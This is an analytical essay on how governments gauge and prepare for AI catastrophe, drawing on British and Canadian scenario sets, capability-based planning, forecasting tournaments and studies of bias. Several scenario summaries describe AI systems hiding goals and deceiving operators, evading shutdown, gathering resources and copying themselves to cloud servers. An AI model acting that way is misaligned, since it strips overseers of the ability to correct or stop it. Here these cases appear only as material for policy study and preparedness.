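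Nobody on either side has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, but the MIT-led estimates can be tested to some extent in 2030. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic under business as usual, and the other six at least 5%, so the expected number that do is at least 2.1, however closely the risks are linked. Five years without a catastrophe would be evidence against the estimates, though only weak evidence if one disaster would have set off many of the others. The business-as-usual estimates can't be fairly tested if governments add safeguards before then, as some already have.

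### Effect on governments

There is no public evidence that any government has changed a priority because of either survey. The MIT-led study got press attention, including Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), but it came out in June 2026, just before a summer of AI break-ins that are a more obvious cause of what governments did that autumn.

The Australian survey was better placed to influence a decision. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, wanted ministers to pause new rules for high-risk AI until someone had identified the gaps in existing law. The press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), from Australians for AI Safety, presented the survey as an answer to that request.

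Good Ancestors formally recommended a national AI safety institute on 29 August 2025, and by 13 January 2026 Australia was about to launch one, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). The timing is consistent with the survey having had some influence. But Australia had already endorsed the role of such institutes at the Seoul summit in 2024, and Good Ancestors itself pointed out that every other signatory had created one. Embarrassment at lagging behind the other signatories may have influenced the decision as much as the experts' scores did.

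The charity's other main proposal, an AI Act, faced more resistance. An article from the University of Queensland (2026) reports that the Productivity Commission sees AI-specific regulation as a "last resort". The article disputes this view, partly by claiming that experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times above that of commercial flying. But the commission argued that badly designed rules could slow innovation and that existing privacy, consumer and discrimination laws might be enough. A higher estimate of the danger makes delay look more harmful, but it doesn't show which new rule would work.

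## Horizon scanning and scenario exercises on AI inside governments

Unlike expert surveys, scenario exercises do not try to estimate how likely an AI disaster is. Britain has published detailed scenario exercises on AI, and Canada has tried a version with more room for extreme outcomes.

### How British officials chose five futures

The British government's foresight team wrote its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform the Bletchley summit. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) became public only in April 2025. Its replacement, the office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out on 15 June 2026.

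For the first set, officials consulted more than 70 experts and looked for critical uncertainties, which are factors that are very important to the future of AI and hard to predict. They settled on five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. They then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations. They checked each outcome against every other and discarded combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

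In 2026 the Government Office for Science kept this structure but made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The scores are relative to what could plausibly happen by 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems well beyond those of 2026.

| World | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
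|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. A score of 1 means progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. A score of 3 means progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. A score of 5 means AI speeds up its own development and outperforms experts at almost everything. Some scenarios share a trajectory, so readers can see how much outcomes depend on other factors. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, but unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other.

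The office does not estimate how likely any of the worlds is. It argues that, unlike risk, deep uncertainty does not go away when officials collect more data or calculate probabilities. This claim is too strong, since three years of new evidence led the office to redraw its own scales. But experts still do not agree on the probabilities, which is enough to justify the method.

The office also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that departments can test their own policies in each scenario. This works less well for Augmented Growth, where the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed safety standards for the most capable systems. A department that wanted to test such an agreement would find it already in place.

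### Where the harms fall

Take-Off contains the clearest catastrophic risk. The leading AI system has picked up goals in training that its developers do not know about, and it hides them well. It already runs critical systems because people caught up in an arms race dismissed the warnings. But there is no mass death by 2030, and the worst outcome, an existential threat, appears only as a possibility in the outlook to 2040.

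Operators also occasionally lose control of AI systems in Open Frontier, the scenario with the lowest capability score. These systems then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. The scenario is useful because it treats loss of control as possible without superintelligence.

Coverage of present harms is uneven. Job losses have their own scale. In Slow Burn, the mildest world, fake media undermine trust in elections and many young people depend on AI companions for friendship or therapy. None of the five narratives deals with fraud or biased decisions, although an annex mentions fraud.

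The method probably explains the gap. A critical uncertainty must be both important and uncertain, and few people doubt that AI-enabled fraud will continue. A harm that occurs in all the scenarios doesn't help distinguish them. Departments can add fraud to each scenario, and the office encourages them to work out what the scenarios mean for their own subjects. But a minister who reads only the published scenarios will learn much more about runaway AI than about fraud.

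The safest scenario, Augmented Growth, depends on dangerous incidents leading to better technical safety and international cooperation. It assumes that Birkland's theory of focusing events holds. That assumption seems optimistic, because by autumn 2026 the Hugging Face breach had produced no binding agreement between the leading AI powers.

### What changed between the editions

| First edition | 2026 edition | Main change |
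|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption lowered from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability lowered from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety lowered from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Part of Take-Off | No longer a separate world |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

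The first set of scenarios deliberately included no largely favourable world, because most of the experts thought governments would have to act to secure AI's benefits and limit its risks. Members of the public who discussed that set found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, but the uniformly difficult scenarios may have skewed their judgment, and the study was small and quick. In 2026 the office added Augmented Growth for balance. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, which overlapped with Knife Edge because both involved misalignment.

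Even without probabilities, a set of scenarios gives some dangers more weight than others. A department that divided its time equally among the scenarios would have spent two-fifths of it on worlds where advanced AI might be misaligned under the old set, but only one-fifth under the new set. However, the one such scenario in the new set, Take-Off, is much more explicit. Its AI system is deceiving its operators, whereas in the first edition one system might have become too capable for anyone to evaluate fully.

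The 2026 summary findings put more emphasis on catastrophic risk than those of the first edition. In the first edition, the Government Office for Science named disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud and biased decisions as present risks that could grow, and said new ones could emerge. It listed work on bias as a "low regret" measure, one that would help in any of the futures. It also noted that many experts considered existential risk very unlikely. The 2026 findings warn of "potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene, and do not mention bias.

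Scenario planning does not explain this shift well, because the office used much the same method both times. AI had improved greatly in between, and the people involved had changed. Staff of the AI Security Institute, which did not exist when officials began the first set, helped write the second.

### Who used the scenarios

The office reports that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios and regularly ask for it, but it does not name the departments. Officials wrote the scenarios for the Bletchley summit, so the scenarios cannot have caused the summit, though they may have influenced what delegates discussed.

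The most detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the 2026 scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and chose three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Officials extended each one further into the future and compared the effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, analysed the transcripts for common themes, and revised the scenarios.

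Some of the department's choices reduced attention to loss of control. It left out Open Frontier, the scenario in which rogue systems cause service outages, although outages are an obvious danger to hospitals. It also changed what security meant in the original scenarios, which was whether AI stays under control and how well malicious actors can exploit it. The department asked instead whether rules could manage risk without making the country less competitive.

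The case study reports no decision that changed as a result of the exercise. This is only weak evidence that it failed, because a good plan may need no changes after a stress test, and officials who do change a plan rarely credit a workshop. The department could show an effect by publishing its plan from before and after the exercise and identifying the scenario in which the first version failed.

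The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the National Risk Register, took part in the workshops for the 2026 scenarios, yet the register came out a month later with no entry for loss of control. Officials had probably finished most of it by then. More time might not have produced one, though, because each entry needs a specific worst case with a likelihood score, and the foresight team deliberately provides no likelihoods. Officials would have had to turn Open Frontier's rogue systems into a single event and put a percentage on it. The Chronic Risks Analysis did not require percentages, but its AI entry also left out loss of control.

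### Two exercises in Canada

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation, listed 35 possible disruptions in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). People inside and outside government judged how likely each was, how much damage it would do and how soon it might come. The top-ranked disruption was a world in which people cannot tell what is true, partly because of AI-generated content. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" also made the top ten, but the entry is about AI spreading faster than society can understand or manage it, not about a system escaping control. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the respondents would have ranked an AI catastrophe.

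A year later, another exercise did address catastrophe. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people came, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. This gave 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios for 2030:

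- AI Stall, in which AI is barely more capable than today
- Precarious Precipice, in which users mostly control advanced AI but society becomes vulnerable to its failures
- Hypercompetition, with two or more superintelligent systems under human control
- Hyperpower, with one superintelligent system under the control of a single company or country
- Rogue ASI, with at least one superintelligent system that nobody can control

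Superintelligence appears in six of the 30 combinations but in three of the five scenarios. In the British set, only Take-Off comes close to superintelligence. The British experts voted for variety, while the Canadian team favoured extreme futures because they are harder to deal with and governments tend to neglect them. Both reasons are sensible, but they produce very different sets, so whoever writes the selection rule strongly influences how prominent catastrophe will be in the discussion.

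Cass-Beggs and da Mota defend the emphasis by arguing that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to prepare. This is an expected-loss argument, so it still depends on probability. Someone who put the chance at 0.005% could accept the reasoning and still spend the money elsewhere.

The main recommendation is that governments start preparing now for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. The organisers sent participants a background paper with the scenarios in advance, so their choice of scenarios partly shaped the conclusion. Both authors worked for a CIGI programme that aims to reduce global risks from advanced AI. They call their findings preliminary, and the report does not necessarily reflect every participant's view. The report is good evidence that Canadian security officials discussed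 loss of control, but not that they would rank it above present harms.

### Playing out an AI race

In a simulation, people make decisions as well as discuss them. Players of the game *Intelligence Rising*, who come from government, companies and universities, act as states and AI developers over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and reports that races between the teams were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements and then struggled to keep them.

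The finding about races is weaker than it looks, because the designers decide how dangerous a race is when they write the rules. The players' behaviour is more informative. If experienced officials break an agreement that they know is in their interest, a real treaty would probably need strong inspections. However, the evidence comes from the people who run the game, and players may not apply what they learned once they return to work.

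### Planning by capability

These exercises give officials vivid scenarios but no list of what to build. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose a way to derive such a list from scenarios without estimating their likelihood. Defence planners have long used similar methods. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down, and the answers do not depend on how likely the scenario is.

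The team begins with a library of scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each threat, it picks three features that each have two possible values, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and looks for scenarios that cover all eight combinations. This makes the team's choices visible. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that American emergency planners used in the 2000s were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities they derived from the scenarios. Availability bias after the attacks of September 2001 may well have contributed to this focus on terrorism.

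The scenarios form one side of a matrix and capabilities form the other. A capability is an action paired with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For every cell, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government then chooses a decision rule, and a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes that rule.

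| Rule | When a capability passes |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | It helps at least partly, has no substitute, and the scenario is existential |

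In a pilot, mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was "decisive only", under which mobilising institutions passed in about one in 28 scenarios (4%) and containing deployed models passed in about nine in 28 (32%). Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept, beginning by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, which costs very little.

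International cooperation was also a low-regret measure in the first British edition, and it was the suggested response to three of the five Canadian scenarios. This agreement is encouraging, but almost anyone can support cooperation in general. The leaders' call of September 2026 was more specific, and Britain did not sign it.

The most worrying result is that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot, with no substitute for any of them. If each capability had an independent 90% chance of being ready, a government would have all 12 ready only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). The team concludes that a single gap would make the response fail. That seems too pessimistic, since a partial response could still limit the damage.

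All of these results are tentative. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They do not put much weight on the ranking, and they estimate that the full matrix would take thousands of judgments. In a rough check, every crisis in their library could occur in at least two of the five British scenarios, though most could not occur in Slow Burn.

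Because the British register does not list AI as an acute risk, they suggest that planning for an AI crisis could start in the National Capabilities Assessment instead.

Because the method assigns no probabilities, every scenario counts equally, and the ranking depends on which scenarios the team wrote. The library has none on fraud, discrimination or job losses. If somebody added eight fraud scenarios, containing deployed models would be decisive in nine of 36 scenarios instead of nine of 28, so its score would fall from 32% to 25%. A refund scheme that was decisive in all eight fraud scenarios would rise from zero to 22%. The ranking would change even though the dangers had not. A ministry could therefore use the method to prepare for a catastrophe, but not to decide how much of its budget to spend on preparing.

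### Why forecasts go unused

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models did most of the drafting under the researchers' direction. The researchers think decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because a forecast does not show how a decision would affect the outcome. For example, a minister who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still does not know whether a new law would change that chance.

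They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the outlook changes under different policies. These would estimate how much a given sum would reduce the risk of loss of control, a figure that treasuries lack. But experts who disagree tenfold about the risk itself are unlikely to estimate a one-tenth reduction reliably. The effectiveness score in capability-based planning is a cruder measure of something similar, and people may be better able to estimate it.

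Officials also have good reasons to distrust the forecasts. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly, and small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use forecasts mainly to choose which futures are worth preparing for. Defence planners likewise prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

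Sarma and colleagues' advice on timing is the most relevant to how governments rank AI harms. They think governments should introduce security measures when a dangerous capability first appears, before it is widely used, but can wait for measured job losses before helping workers. Ministers could then work on both without deciding which is worse. This only partly removes the need to rank them, because retraining schemes and benefit systems take years to build and, as Sarma and colleagues accept, money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones.

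They are wary of tripwires, meaning thresholds that would trigger a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that researchers expected to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They prefer milestones that make officials review their assumptions, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. In their experience, planners rarely use forecasts unless senior people organise the process. Burnham's Cabinet committee could do this in Britain, for example by asking each department which of its plans would fail in the Take-Off scenario.

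## Controlled tests of whether structured methods change judgments

A report on a scenario workshop usually records what people discussed, so readers can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers have measured changes of opinion in experiments, many of them on subjects other than AI.

A changed judgment may also be a worse one. If an official raises the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 5% after a workshop, nobody can check which number was closer to the truth. Researchers therefore test most methods on questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a leader will lose office within a year, and hope that the results carry over to harder questions.

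### Scenario planning and confidence

Early experiments on scenario planning found opposite effects on students' confidence in their forecasts. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast quantities such as a firm's market share and give a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after using scenarios, which showed they had become less confident. That is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. But Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) reported that psychology undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident than a control group when forecasting subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead.

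*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests two reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students chose issues they already knew about. Someone who knows a market may use a scenario to notice what could go wrong, while someone with no prior opinion about Chicago's murder rate may just believe the scenario. Most ministers are probably more like the second person when they first read about runaway AI.

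Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning made them less prone to the framing effect. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, so this result may only mean that they liked the method.

To test people who make such decisions for a living, Phadnis and colleagues ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies with freight executives, government planners, military staff and academics. The participants judged real investments, such as highways and ports, over a 30-year horizon. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of organisations similar in every group. Each group discussed its scenario in the morning, and in the afternoon everyone compared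 all the groups' results.

| Agency | Pairs of judgments | Result after all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 343 | 55.1% of judgments changed; support for investments fell from 80% to 73% |
| Ocean port | 285 | 69.5% of judgments changed; average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency | 351 | Choice of the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

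In the first two workshops, a judgment counted as changed if the person altered either the recommendation or their confidence in it. The workshops had no control group, and people asked about their confidence twice in one week often give different answers. Some of the changes would therefore have happened without any scenarios.

The direction of the changes is more informative. At the port, after people had worked with only one scenario, 63% of the changed judgments about investments that suited it had become more favourable, compared with 31% for investments that the group considered wasteful in that scenario. The comparison is partly circular, because the same people had just voted on which investments suited the scenario. Even so, it gives some experimental support to the worry that whoever picks a scenario also influences the conclusion. For example, a committee will probably favour emergency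 shutdown powers after spending a day on an escaped AI system, but refunds after a day on fraud.

Participants who began completely certain changed 37% of their judgments after one scenario, compared with 76% for everyone else. Part of this gap exists because a person who is already completely certain can't become more certain.

The move towards flexible strategies at the federal agency is the most encouraging result for AI policy. Under deep uncertainty, a fund that officials can shift between fraud and loss of control may be better than a fixed programme for either. But the 351 pairs came from only 27 people, who each judged 13 kinds of infrastructure. The researchers tested the difference as if all the answers were independent, so the result is less certain than their p-value implies.

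### How detail raises probabilities

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described scenario exercises that made forecasts worse. He asked specialists about the futures of Canada and Japan, including whether Quebec would leave Canada. When they worked through detailed versions of each future, they judged so many of them likely that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. This happened most to the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research, but they could also see how almost anything might happen.

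Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had explained this kind of error in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is:

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. Splitting A into parts usually increases its total support, which is called the unpacking effect, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make those possibilities more vivid. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States have natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes rose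 from 32% to 53%.

Suppose an official compares "an AI catastrophe within five years", with a support of 4, to "no AI catastrophe", with a support of 96. The judged probability is 4 / (4 + 96), or 4%. A workshop then splits the catastrophe into pathways:

| Pathway | Support |
|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to design a pathogen | 3 |
| An AI system escapes control | 2 |
| AI-assisted attacks disable the power grid | 2 |
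| Anything else | 1 |
| Total | 8 |

The probability is now 8 / (8 + 96), or 7.7%. This would raise the likelihood score on the British register from 3 to 4, although nobody in the workshop had learned anything new about AI.

The lower figure could still be the wrong one. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed branches that had accounted for a large share of the failures, people should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but they raised it to only 14%. People who see the phrase "AI catastrophe" without a list of ways it could happen may likewise overlook most of what it covers.

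A fairer procedure is to unpack both sides. The official could also list ways the five years might pass without a catastrophe: progress slows, safeguards work, attackers fail, or a small accident leads to better rules. If this doubles the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 192, the probability falls back to 8 / 200, or 4%. Odd examples can have the opposite effect from typical ones. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people considered an event less likely when its description listed unusual cases. A workshop that illustrated AI catastrophe with far-fetched stories could therefore lower the estimate.

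Schoemaker argued that scenarios are useful because they set one bias against another. Detail makes neglected futures seem more likely, which offsets people's overconfidence in the future they expect. This could help an official who assumes that the next five years will be like the last five, but the same exercise would add to the error of an official who is already frightened of AI. The person running the workshop can't easily know which kind of official is taking part.

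### Debate between people who disagree

Argument between well-informed people might correct the distortions that scenarios can introduce into estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

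*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts for that year, so for distant events they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

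The two groups remained far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.1%.

FRI followed up in April and May 2023 with 22 people whom it chose because they disagreed strongly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median answers of 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts:

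| Question | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

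The gap in percentage points between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe shrank by about a fifth, but the concerned group's estimate was still 167 times the sceptics'. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Groups selected for extreme answers also tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, so a small move towards the middle is weak evidence of persuasion.

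Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought very capable AI was likely this century, but they disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, how well society would respond and, above all, how fast it would all happen. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed after humans arrived on most continents.

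The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. It points out that the groups would already disagree less if a single question could resolve their disagreement.

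The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger. The AI break-ins of mid-2026 are roughly that kind of evidence, though hacking another organisation is different from avoiding shutdown. Researchers could easily ask the same 22 people the original questions again to see whether these events had changed the views that argument had left unchanged. Rosenberg published a peer-reviewed account of the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), before the break-ins.

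Shorter trials had mixed results. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each participant one of four texts: a vivid account of AI in the near future, two other warnings about technology, and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid account had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they divided evenly, so the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point on its five-point scale.

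*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a larger change at a Harvard talk about AI and extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk from largely unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject before the talk, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Respondents also became more confident, especially those who had known little about the subject.

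Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the book it promoted, and the audience had chosen to attend. There was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, even anonymously. The survey is therefore better evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' opinions than that it makes them better informed. It is also weak evidence about priorities. The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but the question placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so respondents didn't have to trade one priority against another.

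### Delphi studies and forecasting training

According to the usual explanation of Delphi studies, such as the MIT-led survey, the group's median moves towards the truth because people who know the answer keep their estimates, while people who are guessing move towards the median.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of individual judgments in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than groups that discussed the question normally in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. This is fairly good evidence for the method, although these counts don't show how large the differences were. Many of the participants were students, and they often answered general-knowledge questions whose answers the researchers could look up.

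The account is less convincing for AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the answer. The people who refuse to change their estimates may be the best informed, or they may have staked their careers on a particular number. In the earlier example, nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 20%. Suppose the tenth is right but drops to 2% after seeing the others' answers. The panel will then agree more closely, but its mean will fall from 2.09% to 0.29%, further from the correct answer of 20%.

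Barbara Mellers and colleagues published the best-known test of training in 2014. They entered a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency and randomly assigned their volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork. One kind of training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates, and watch for common biases. Both this training and working in teams made forecasts more accurate. Training in scenario thinking helped less.

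A later analysis by Welton Chang and colleagues covered four years of the tournament and found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy scores by a modest 6–11%. These scores measure the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, with zero being perfect, so a typical forecaster might go from 0.20 to about 0.18. The first lesson in the training is hard to apply to AI catastrophe, though, for lack of past cases.

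### Tests on analysts and officials

Intelligence services already use structured methods to reduce bias. In one of the most popular, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists hypotheses along one side of a grid and evidence along the other, marks where they conflict, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. An AI risk unit might use this method to decide whether criminals, a foreign state or an AI system acting alone caused an unexplained breach.

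In a study published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem where the correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced their tendency to favour an initial belief was mixed, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

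Mandel, Dhami and Christopher Karvetski had reported in 2018 that simple arithmetic did more to improve analysts' accuracy. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged several analysts' answers. A ministry could do the same with estimates that the unpacking effect has inflated. If officials give four mutually exclusive futures 40%, 35%, 30% and 20%, the total is 125%, and dividing each by 1.25 gives 32%, 28%, 24% and 16%. The correction assumes that detail has inflated every future in proportion, so it won't help if the workshop examined only one of them in detail.

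The largest study of officials gives more reason to think training helps. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, or accepting wrong claims as true. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The training consisted of showing them data on patterns of overconfidence (Dartmouth, *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, 2025).

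A difference between the tasks could explain why this result seems to conflict with the 1978 experiment on causes of death, in which explaining people's errors to them hardly helped. People who learn that most people are overconfident can move every estimate towards 50% without knowing anything else. It is harder to correct for overestimating how common memorable dangers are, because people still have to work out which estimates to change and by how much. An official judging AI catastrophe has this harder task, and moving a 1% estimate towards 50% could make it much less accurate.

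None of these researchers tested serving ministers, and most measured probabilities or confidence rather than priorities. The transport workshops came closest to measuring a ranking, because participants divided 100 points among the investments. A government could adapt the earlier budget-splitting experiment on vivid news. It would randomly assign half the officials to a day of scenarios and the rest to a day of ordinary briefings, then ask them all to divide the money.

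### Accuracy about events that have never happened

The persuasion tournament included short-run questions so that researchers could later check whether the most accurate forecasters held a particular view of the long-run dangers. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

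| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts predicted all four outcomes better than the superforecasters did. After the Olympiad result alone, an observer should give the experts' view of AI progress about 3.7 times as much weight, relative to the superforecasters' view, as before. If the four outcomes were independent, the factor would be about 65. It is probably much closer to 3.7, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all four.

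But these questions are about how capable AI would become, and the sceptics and concerned experts of 2023 largely agreed about its long-run capabilities. Faster progress should worry someone who thinks capable systems are dangerous, but it need not change the mind of someone who expects people to keep them under control.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts had predicted faster change in both fields, and they were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply extending existing trends. FRI found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

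A government therefore can't settle the argument by listening to whoever has the best record. Records can even mislead when the events are rare. Suppose five independent disasters each have a true 10% chance. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none happens, and then a forecaster who gave each one 0.1% will score better than one who correctly said 10%. Similarly, a rule that always predicts "no change" will have a perfect record on AI catastrophe until one happens.

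Better forecasters, whether human or AI, won't remove this difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI systems had already matched superforecasters on questions about data series, and that one now ranks above them on questions from prediction markets. Ministries may soon get good short-run forecasts very cheaply. These could help with predicting next year's fraud losses, where officials can compare each forecast with the result and learn how far to trust it.

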